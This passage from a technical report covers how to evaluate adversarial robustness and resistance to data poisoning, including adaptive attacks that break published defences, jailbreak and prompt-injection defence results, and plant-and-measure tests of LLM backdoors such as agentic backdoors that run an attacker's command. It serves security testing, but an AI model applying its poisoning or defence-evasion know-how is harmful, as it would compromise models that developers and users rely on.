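5. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2, usually for between ten and a thousand rounds, and check whether the label has changed.

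Each round computes x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾))), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and P is the projection. A single round with a full-sized step is the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack.

PGD takes little compute and is often effective, but it depends entirely on the gradient. A toy detector, for example, reads two numbers between 0 and 1 and rounds each to the nearest tenth. It computes a score, s = 2x₁ − x₂, from the rounded numbers and raises an alarm if s is above zero. The detector catches all ten intrusions in the test set. Two of them score 0.1, six score 0.2, one scores 0.5 and one scores 0.6. The attacker may shift each input number by up to 0.1.

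| Attack | Intrusions that get past | Robust accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, starting from the original input | 0 | 100% |
| One random change per intrusion | About 2 on average | About 80% |
| PGD that ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient | 8 | 20% |

Ordinary PGD fails because a tiny change does not alter a rounded number, so the gradient is zero and the attack never changes the input. Without the rounding, the gradient shows that the attacker should lower x₁ and raise x₂. Moving an intrusion from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.7) lowers its score from 0.2 to −0.1, so it no longer triggers the alarm.

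The attacker can lower any score by at most 0.3, so the detector will still catch the last two intrusions, and its robustness is exactly 20 percent. All three rows test the same detector. A tester who ran only ordinary PGD would have reported perfect robustness, and one random guess per input would have exposed the mistake.

### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. They also thought that testers relied too heavily on one kind of attack. Their answer was AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all four fail:

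- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps to explore the allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if too few recent steps have raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss and tries to push the input into each of nine specific wrong classes.
- FAB, from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the greatest loss within the limit.
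- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, looks at the model's output scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids a problem that cross-entropy has with overconfident models. Suppose a model gives three classes scores of 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The correct class then has a probability of 84 percent, and cross-entropy has a useful gradient. If the model multiplies all its scores by 100, its decisions stay the same, but the probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero. The multiplication doesn't affect DLR, because DLR divides one gap between scores by another. For an input that the model classifies correctly, the untargeted form is −(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃), where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores in descending order. In the example, it equals −0.67 with either set of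 scores.

The table shows why testing with one attack is not enough. It gives Croce and Hein's results for three models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at a limit of about 8/255. The figures are percentages of images still classified correctly.

| Model | No attack | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
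| Plain adversarial training (Madry and others, 2018) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| A defence by Pang and others (2020) | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| A k-winners-take-all network (Xiao and others, 2020) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The three gradient attacks gave very similar results on the adversarially trained model. On the defence by Pang and others, a tester using only APGD-CE would have reported 89 percent robust accuracy for a model that has no robustness. FAB failed completely on the k-winners network, where the gradient-free attack was the most effective.

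Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### Gradient masking

The rounding in the toy detector is an example of gradient masking, in which part of a model makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial inputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in much of the leading work of the time. They studied nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and circumvented seven.

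The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sorts the causes of obfuscated gradients into three groups. Gradients shatter when a step is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. They become random when the model or its preprocessing is random. They vanish or explode when the computation is very long, as when a network repeatedly takes its own output as input.

Attackers can work around these problems. If a step has no usable gradient, they can run the real model forwards but substitute a smooth approximation for that step when computing the gradient. The third attack on the toy detector used this technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a step is random, they can average the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation.

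New architectures are prone to gradient masking because designers add operations that are hard to differentiate, for reasons unrelated to security, usually efficiency. In a mixture of experts, the gradient describes the effect of small changes while the router's choice of experts stays fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if a token went to a different expert.

State space models can have vanishing gradients. If the decay factor αₜ is 0.3 for a hundred tokens in a row, the gradient for an earlier token shrinks by a factor of about 10⁵² along that path, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. An attacker might restore the earlier token's influence by changing the tokens in between, but projected gradient descent (PGD) would have no gradient pointing towards that change. This problem follows from the design, but how far it distorts a real test will depend on the trained model.

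### A network designed to mask its gradients

Xiao and others deliberately built masking into the k-winners-take-all network by replacing the usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the outputs 0.9, 0.5, 0.49 and 0.1 become 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0. If the third output rises by 0.02, the layer keeps it and sets the second to zero instead. Many such switches across layers make the network's final output jump in response to tiny changes in the input.

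The designers reported a robust accuracy of 13.1 percent after ordinary training and 50.0 percent after adversarial training. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested both versions with perturbations limited to 8/255. They first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with 20 to 40 in the original tests, and the loss fluctuated without reliable progress. They then plotted the loss around a single image and found flat plateaus separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1 percent to the input, so the gradient on one plateau could not be used to predict the loss on the next.

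Tramèr and colleagues therefore computed the gradient at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the input and followed the average, which reflects the general slope across many plateaus. After 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0 percent for the ordinary model and 0.16 percent for the adversarially trained one. The new activation function had removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training, which by itself leaves a comparable network with about 44 percent accuracy under AutoAttack.

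AutoAttack had measured 18.50 percent robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network of this design. The two tests may have used different versions of the network, since the originally reported figures differ slightly, but AutoAttack's fixed attacks probably still overstated its robustness considerably.

In the original evaluation's black-box test, the designers built adversarial inputs on a separately trained copy of the network and tried them on the target. They treated this as the strongest black-box attack available. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that they did not test an attacker who can query the network directly.

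### Spiking networks

Spiking networks inherently mask gradients. Each unit accumulates input until it reaches a threshold and then emits a spike, so its output is either 0 or 1. The slope of that output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. To train such a network, developers use a surrogate gradient, which replaces the spike with a smooth curve when they compute gradients.

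The surrogate that works best for training may not work best for an attack, but many published tests reused the training surrogate to attack the network. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) tried seven surrogates with the same automatic PGD attack, leaving the network unchanged. The success rate depended heavily on the surrogate, and the worst choice varied between experiments, so a tester cannot settle on one surrogate in advance.

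*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking a network with the same surrogate gradient used to train it may give "a false sense of security". The paper runs each attack with several surrogate gradients and counts the attack as successful if any of them works. It also includes Square Attack, which needs no surrogate gradient.

An attack built for the architecture is not always the strongest. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023), one network kept 26.51 percent accuracy under an attack designed for spiking networks, but 19.65 percent under PGD with several surrogates.

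A similar problem arises with spiking networks trained by local learning, which updates layers from local signals instead of passing an exact error signal back through the whole network. These networks appeared more robust than conventionally trained ones. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) attributes much of this apparent robustness to the random matrices used in some local methods, which distort the gradients an attacker computes. It proposes a hybrid attack that measures these networks' robustness more accurately.

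Some of the robustness of spiking networks may still be real. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one family of undefended spiking networks resisted attacks about as well as several purpose-built defences, while another family did not. It attributes the difference to sparse gradients, meaning that few input values affect the loss, and it checked gradient sizes to rule out masking. The argument is reasonable, but the study also traces part of the sparsity to the surrogate, which the attacker uses to calculate gradients but the running network does not use. Attacks that use other surrogates or no gradients are therefore better evidence of whether the robustness is real than the gradients themselves.

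### The record of adaptive attacks

After the failures of 2018, researchers largely accepted that they needed adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific model and defence being tested. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Better testing practice improved reliability less than one would hope. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had undergone some adaptive testing, and used existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of every one well below what had been claimed. The designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

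One of the thirteen defenses tried to detect adversarial inputs by adding random noise and checking whether the model's scores shifted unusually. Its designers claimed to detect 71.4 percent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until their scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and detection fell to 17 percent. When they also accounted for the noise, detection fell to zero. The original evaluation had shown no clear warning signs, so a tester who looked only for suspicious numbers would have passed the defense.

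Another defence was so random that it misclassified 5 to 10 percent of unaltered images on each run. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the model misclassified it.

The same pattern has appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. These included added instructions, training on known attacks, filters that screen inputs or outputs, and hidden checks that the attacker supposedly does not know about. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

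The original tests overstated resistance mainly because they used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attacks with small budgets. One defence let through 2 percent of attacks on a fixed benchmark, but 96 percent when Nasr and colleagues searched for new ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, the participants collectively broke every one, while the automated search broke 69 percent. Although this compares hundreds of people with one method, it shows that the automated search overestimated resistance.

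Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and asked whether each defence could fail, not how much effort breaking it would take. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and an operator also cares about how much effort an attack takes. Still, the results show that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is not evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

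### Current scores on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to published models under common limits on how much each input can be altered. *RobustBench* (2020) lists the CIFAR-10 entry from October 2020 with a score of 65.87 percent at a limit of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the best score on that track as 75.28 percent, for a large convolutional network that classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first, but with the same architecture, WideResNet-94-16. The two rankings may come from different versions of the leaderboard.

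So the best model on a small and heavily studied task still fails on about a quarter of images under changes of 3 percent in brightness. The averages are much lower:

| Task and limit | Models | Average accuracy without attack | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100 (one hundred classes), 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

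Robustness also reduces accuracy on normal inputs. Bunzel found that robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than conventionally trained models. Many of the comparisons were between similar rather than identical architectures, but the gap was 7.9 points where the architectures matched exactly.

The leaderboard's scores are upper bounds on robustness. They are fairly credible for conventional networks after adversarial training, because many people have attacked such networks for years without the scores collapsing as the k-winners design's did. The leaderboard excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero, since standard attacks cannot assess them properly. This rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but it means the standard score may not be informative for a new architecture with discrete steps.

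### Checks on the attack

Before trusting a high robust accuracy, an evaluator has to show that the attack could have succeeded. Several checks that take little compute help show this, and most of them come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and later work.

An attack's success rate cannot fall as the limit on changes to the input grows, because a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one did. With no limit, the rate must reach 100 percent, since the attacker can replace the input with a genuine example of another class. Even a limit of half the brightness range lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square. The model must then give every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy cannot exceed 10 percent.

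Some published results violate these rules. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) examined a defence whose designers claimed that attacks succeeded less than 30 percent of the time, even when the limit on pixel changes was twice the full range of pixel values. In one of their plots, an attack's success rate dropped from 20 percent to under 10 percent as the limit increased. Both results point to a faulty attack, and a better one reduced the model's accuracy to zero at a limit of 0.25.

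A white-box attack must do at least as well as a black-box attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that a white-box attacker can ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack. If a black-box attack does better, the tester has probably run a poor white-box attack. The k-winners network fails this check in the AutoAttack results above, where the black-box Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44 percent and the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32.34 percent. An attack with many steps must also do at least as well as one with a single step, and the tester should keep adding steps and random starts until the result stops changing.

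The attack software also needs checking. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python libraries returned the last point of the search even if an earlier point had already fooled the model. This discards successful attacks and inflates robust accuracy. Saving the best point and running it through the finished model again avoids the problem.

Passing all these checks does not prove that an attack is strong, as the noise-based detector showed. For a new architecture, the evaluator also has to list the operations in the design that could stop a standard attack and rewrite the attack for each one.

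| Operation | Why the standard attack stalls | How to rewrite the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding or spikes | The gradient is zero or undefined | Substitute smooth curves when computing the gradient, and try several |
| Choosing the top few units or experts | The gradient describes only the current choice | Average gradients over shifted inputs; add a search for inputs that change the choice |
| Random steps | Each run gives a different gradient | Average over many runs, and measure the error rate without an attack |
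| Long recurrences | The gradient for early input shrinks to zero | Search over early and late input together; add attacks without gradients |
| Extreme output scores | Cross-entropy becomes flat | Use a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores |

The long recurrence is the most obvious concern in the company's new intrusion detector. To test for hidden-state poisoning, a tester would need to search for traffic that erases evidence of an intrusion from the model's memory, as well as traffic that lowers the current score. The altered traffic must remain valid.

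### Whether adaptive testing is too subjective

Adaptive testing depends on the tester's skill, and Tramèr and colleagues state that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Two competent testers may report different figures for the same model, and neither can know how much further a third would get. An unusual architecture may score well only because few people know how to attack it.

The objection holds only for failed attacks. However hard a successful adversarial input was to find, anyone with the model can check it in seconds by running the model on it and measuring how far it differs from the original input. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or adversarial inputs to the designers of all thirteen defences, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

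A failed attempt to break a model is much harder to interpret than a successful one. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The strength of that evidence depends on who tried, for how long and with what access, so a report should include those details and the attacks that failed.

Testers can keep some repeatability by reporting two figures. AutoAttack with its standard settings gives a figure that others can reproduce and compare between models. The best adaptive attack gives a lower figure that is closer to the model's true robustness. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack result and the best-known result for each model. In a matched comparison of two architectures, testers should also put roughly equal effort into adapting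 attacks to each, or the design that gets less effort will look safer.

Researchers have automated parts of this testing. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, split known attacks into reusable components and had a program search for combinations that suited each model. On ten of the 24 defences tested, the program found between 3.0 and 50.8 percent more adversarial inputs than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. This weakens the claim that adapting an attack requires a person, although the program can only combine components that people have supplied. Before running its main tests, *Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of the checks, including the comparison between white-box and black-box attacks.

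Language models may eventually write the attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an agent that broke 75 percent of defences written as exercises but only 13 percent of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21 percent of the real ones. These figures date from March 2025 and probably understate what a current agent could do, because models have improved a lot since then.

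For now, a successful automated attack demonstrates a vulnerability as well as a human attack does, and it is easier to repeat. When an automated attack fails, however, it is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed human attack, especially on a new architecture, because the program may have no component for the operation that makes the architecture new.

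## Measuring resistance to poisoned training data

A tester can attack a finished model with adversarial inputs, but a finished model reveals little about how its design would cope with poisoned data. If its training data was clean, the model has never met the attack. The tester has to train new models on data that contains known poison, and find out how much poison it takes to change their behaviour. (Searching a finished model for a backdoor that somebody may already have planted is a different test.)

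Resistance to poisoned data matters most for detectors that keep learning after deployment. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) points out that attackers can insert poisoned samples into a malware detector's training feeds without controlling the labels.

### Resistance depends on training as well as design

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, trained some networks on poisoned data with their internal features frozen and others with features that adapted to the data, as they do in most modern networks. Their theory, worked out for a single artificial neuron, predicts that when a fraction π of one class is poisoned, the required trigger strength scales as π^(−1/2) with frozen features and π^(−1/4) with adapting ones. An attacker who cuts the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 would therefore need a trigger 10 times stronger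 in the frozen case and about 3.2 times stronger in the adapting case. In experiments on three small image datasets, a weaker trigger was enough to backdoor the networks with adapting features at every poisoned fraction.

Resistance to poisoning is therefore a property of an architecture and a training method together, and a test result has to name both.

### Three kinds of poisoning

To measure poisoning that lowers general accuracy, a tester trains matched models on clean and poisoned data and compares them on clean test inputs. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) did this for language models in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They measured the relative rise Δ in perplexity, a score that increases as a model gets worse at predicting text, and found roughly Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the fraction of training tokens that is poisoned. Both C and a varied with model size and training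 time. The percentage of training data that is poisoned is a natural unit for this kind of attack, although the same percentage harms some models more than others.

For targeted poisoning, the tester has to choose target inputs and count how many answers change. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) used 30 malware files that the attacker wanted to pass as harmless and 30 harmless files that the attacker wanted flagged. It averaged results over eight detectors and reported the amount of poisoned data both per target and for all 60 targets together. Both figures are useful because each target needs its own poisoned samples.

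Testing for a backdoor requires at least two measurements, with and without the trigger, because a test without the trigger would miss the backdoor. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) raised the poisoned share of three text datasets from 0.5 to 10 percent, and accuracy without the trigger stayed around 90 percent. On a hate speech dataset, the attack's success rate rose from 0 to about 60 percent over the same range.

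### The plant-and-measure test

To measure resistance to backdoors, the tester plants one deliberately:

1. Choose a target behaviour that is harmless, easy to score and absent from clean models, such as switching language. Choose a trigger that ordinary data does not contain.
2. Prepare training sets with increasing numbers of poisoned samples, starting from zero, mixed into the clean data that the real model would use.
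3. Train several models at each dose, changing only the seed, and take each one through every stage of training that the real model will undergo.
4. Measure the attack success rate with the trigger, the accuracy without it, and the near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally.
5. Plot attack success against dose, with one point for each model.

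The curve can be summarised by the smallest dose at which most seeds learn the backdoor. The higher this dose, the more resistant the combination of design and training. The near-trigger inputs show how precise the backdoor is. If a model changed language after any odd phrase, people would probably notice in ordinary use.

The number of seeds tested matters a great deal near the threshold. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a smaller dataset). At one setting, four models that differed only in their seed had attack success rates from 23 to 99.7 percent, although their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other. If three models out of three fail to learn a backdoor, the chance that the next one learns it could still be as high as 63 percent (at 95 percent confidence, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05).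 Ten failures out of ten lower that limit to 26 percent.

The range of poisoning rates to test depends on the threat model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most research poisons 5 percent of the training data or less, because it assumes the attacker is an outsider with limited access. A malicious model builder could poison all of the data, so tests that cover this threat need higher rates.

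The measured threshold also depends on how effective the poison is. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes a method for selecting sets of poisoned examples that work better together, so a test with randomly chosen poison may make a model look more resistant than it is. Weak attacks inflate robust accuracy in the same way.

### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues ran this test on pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained transformers with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They repeated each combination of model size and data amount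 with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured its success by how much the perplexity of the model's output rose when they added the trigger to 300 test prompts. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

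The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. These made up 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model. The larger model saw more than 20 times as much clean text but learned the backdoor just as well.

### What changed the count and what did not

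Full pretraining is expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied other factors by resuming training from published checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of Pythia-6.9B, an open model. They used poisoned data to try to make the model switch from English to German.

- They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success, whatever the share.
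- Packing many poisoned samples into each batch made the attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses up many samples in one update.
- They started from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the run's 143,000 batches, with the learning rate (the size of each update) held equal. All three learned the backdoor after four fully poisoned batches. At 1,024 samples per batch, that is about 4,100 samples, so 250 is no universal constant even within this one study.
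- Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in, even among models that had all started near 100 percent success. Near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly, which left the backdoor harder to notice.

The number of poisoned samples mattered most in fine-tuning too. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo passed an 80 percent success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. An equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to these runs implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned samples needed for that success rate by only about a sixth, though they warn that other equations would fit as well. Reducing the learning rate sixteenfold had a much larger effect, raising the required number from 20 to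 90.

Later training can also weaken a backdoor. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the attack success rate fell below 30 percent. These examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could choose such examples only by luck.

### Why doses should be counts

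The same percentage limit on unchecked training data can be far too lax for one model but may be adequate for another. If a developer allows up to 0.001 percent of training tokens to come from unchecked sources, the limit for the 13-billion-parameter model is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents, which is six times the dose that planted a backdoor. For the 600-million-parameter model, it is 120,000 tokens, or about 71 documents, which is fewer than the dose that failed.

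A tester should therefore state doses as numbers of poisoned samples, along with their average length. Percentages still help estimate how much of the training data an attacker can reach. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27 percent of one widely used training set. That is more than 1,600 times the share that was enough to poison their largest model.

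Pallakonda and colleagues tested the idea independently in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Their planted behaviour was harder to learn than gibberish because the model had to take an extra, hidden action with a software tool while also doing what the user had asked. No run learned it reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49 percent of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the percentage of poisoned examples.

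The amount of clean data still matters. In the same runs, clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 successfully backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2 percent of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

Adding clean data can also make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, and it never showed the planted behaviour. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it showed the behaviour on 72 percent of prompts with the trigger. Similarly, a small classifier of handwritten digits trained with 500 poisoned images misread 9.8 percent of marked test digits as the attacker intended, and 60.5 percent when 9,000 clean images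 were added. Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples provide the contrast that teaches a model to link the behaviour to the trigger in particular, which is missing when every training example contains the trigger.

Clean data does not always strengthen a poisoning attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports one that clean data can weaken. But because clean data sometimes does strengthen an attack, a tester who trains only on the poisoned samples to save time may conclude that they are harmless. The clean data in the test should resemble the real training data, and the report should give the number of clean and poisoned samples.

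### Harder behaviours and later training

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is simple, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same reservation about applying the figure of 250 to attacks that steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour, in which the backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then put them through a full course of clean training as agents that operate a computer. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked, which favours the attacker.

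With one type of trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents gave a success rate of just 1.4 percent in the largest model, and about 500,000 gave 20 percent. These figures come from one seed, and about 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500, so the variation at the lower doses is mostly noise. Still, 2,500 documents had very little effect, even though that is ten times the number that was enough for gibberish.

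| Study | Stage of training | Planted behaviour | Dose and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 100 documents failed, 250 worked |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switch to German | 50 to 90 samples for over 80% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hidden extra action | Under 750 examples failed, about 1,000 often worked |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean training as an agent | Run the attacker's command | 2,500 documents gave 1.4%, about 500,000 gave 20% |

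The style of the poisoned documents affected Hu and colleagues' results more than almost anything else. With a different type of trigger and the same share of poisoned text, the attack on the largest model succeeded 3.2 percent of the time with one style and 92.7 percent with another. A tester who had tried only the weaker style would have concluded that the model was resistant.

A threshold applies only to the behaviour, style of poison and course of training that were tested. A tester should plant at least one behaviour about as complex as the attack the operator fears, and measure it after the last stage of training.

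### State space models, mixtures of experts and small classifiers

Souly and colleagues pretrained only dense transformers that generate text one token at a time, so their result doesn't establish how many poisoned examples a backdoor requires in any other architecture. Researchers studying other designs have mostly tested whether a backdoor is possible, without establishing that number.

In *BadViM*, Wu (2025) planted a backdoor in Vision Mamba, an image classifier built on a state space model, by adding a term to the training objective. The term pushes the hidden states of images with the trigger towards those of the target class. An attacker who can only tamper with data could not change the objective, so the experiment shows that a state space model can hold a backdoor but does not measure how much poisoned data an attacker would need to plant one. Le Mercier and colleagues studied hidden-state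 poisoning, which is a form of evasion, so their work does not measure resistance to poisoned training data.

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) inserts backdoors into mixture-of-experts models and gives the amount of poisoned data as a ratio. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) varies the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1 to 2.5 percent and reports no known earlier benchmark for that design. Comparing either measure with the 250 documents requires knowing the size of the training set.

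Direct comparisons between architectures are weak so far. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) poisoned GPT-2, two LLaMA-type models and Mistral-7B, found the highest attack success on GPT-2, and concluded that architecture plays a critical role. But all four are transformers, and they differ in size and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a study of small classifiers, leaves the comparison with convolutional networks and vision transformers to future work.

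The count may well differ with the architecture. In a mixture of experts, each expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it, so poisoned tokens that always go to the same few experts make up a larger share of those experts' training data. A state space model has to keep the trigger in its hidden state until it gives its answer, which may make a backdoor harder to plant when the trigger comes early. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. A tester could check the second by placing the trigger at several distances from the end of the input.

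An architectural component can also create new kinds of trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) exploits positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents each token's position in the sequence. The trigger is the length of the input, so the input contains no suspicious words. With 90 poisoned samples, the attack had an average success rate of 91 percent. A test that used only unusual words as triggers would not have covered this weakness.

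### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

A plant-and-measure test with three doses and three seeds requires nine training runs, and no company will pretrain its largest language model nine extra times. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so one run of the 13-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as 470 runs of the 600-million-parameter one.

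Testers can instead use small versions of the architecture, or resume training from a checkpoint. The best evidence for using small versions is the main result of Souly and colleagues, who found that the threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents at every model size. *MetaBackdoor* also reports success rates close to 100 percent at every size from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, but rates that near the maximum can't show whether the threshold changed with size.

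Other results suggest that tests on small models overestimate how well larger ones resist poisoning. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poisoned data. Their most effective attack succeeded 13.1 percent of the time on the smallest model, 51.9 percent on the middle one and 92.7 percent on the largest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that planting a reliable backdoor by fine-tuning took 23 poisoned examples on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but 15 or fewer on one with 7 billion.

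If a backdoor works in a small version of the model, there is good reason to expect that the full model is vulnerable too, but resistance in the small version is only weak evidence that the full model is safe. Testing three or more sizes shows whether the amount of poisoned data needed to plant a backdoor rises or falls with model size. If it falls, testers should assume that it keeps falling at larger sizes.

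Resuming training from a checkpoint takes even less compute. Some of the Pythia experiments took only 300 steps, about 0.2 percent of the full run. Like full pretraining, they showed that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. The three checkpoints also gave similar results, which is encouraging. But the full runs planted a backdoor that produces gibberish, while the resumed runs planted one that switches the output language, so Souly and colleagues never measured the same threshold with both methods. The earliest checkpoint also gave noisier results at its original, higher learning rate. Before relying on checkpoints for a new architecture, a tester should compare the two methods once on a small version of it.

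The objection is weak for small security models. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) retrained small malware classifiers with different numbers of poisoned samples. The company's intrusion detector probably has a few million parameters, so the company can do the same. Testing six doses with five seeds on two architectures takes 60 short training runs. The highest dose should be the number of records that an intruder could realistically get into the traffic used for retraining. Because the detector retrains every week, the tester should also spread the same number of records over several weeks to see whether small doses add up.

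## Looking for hidden backdoors in weights and code

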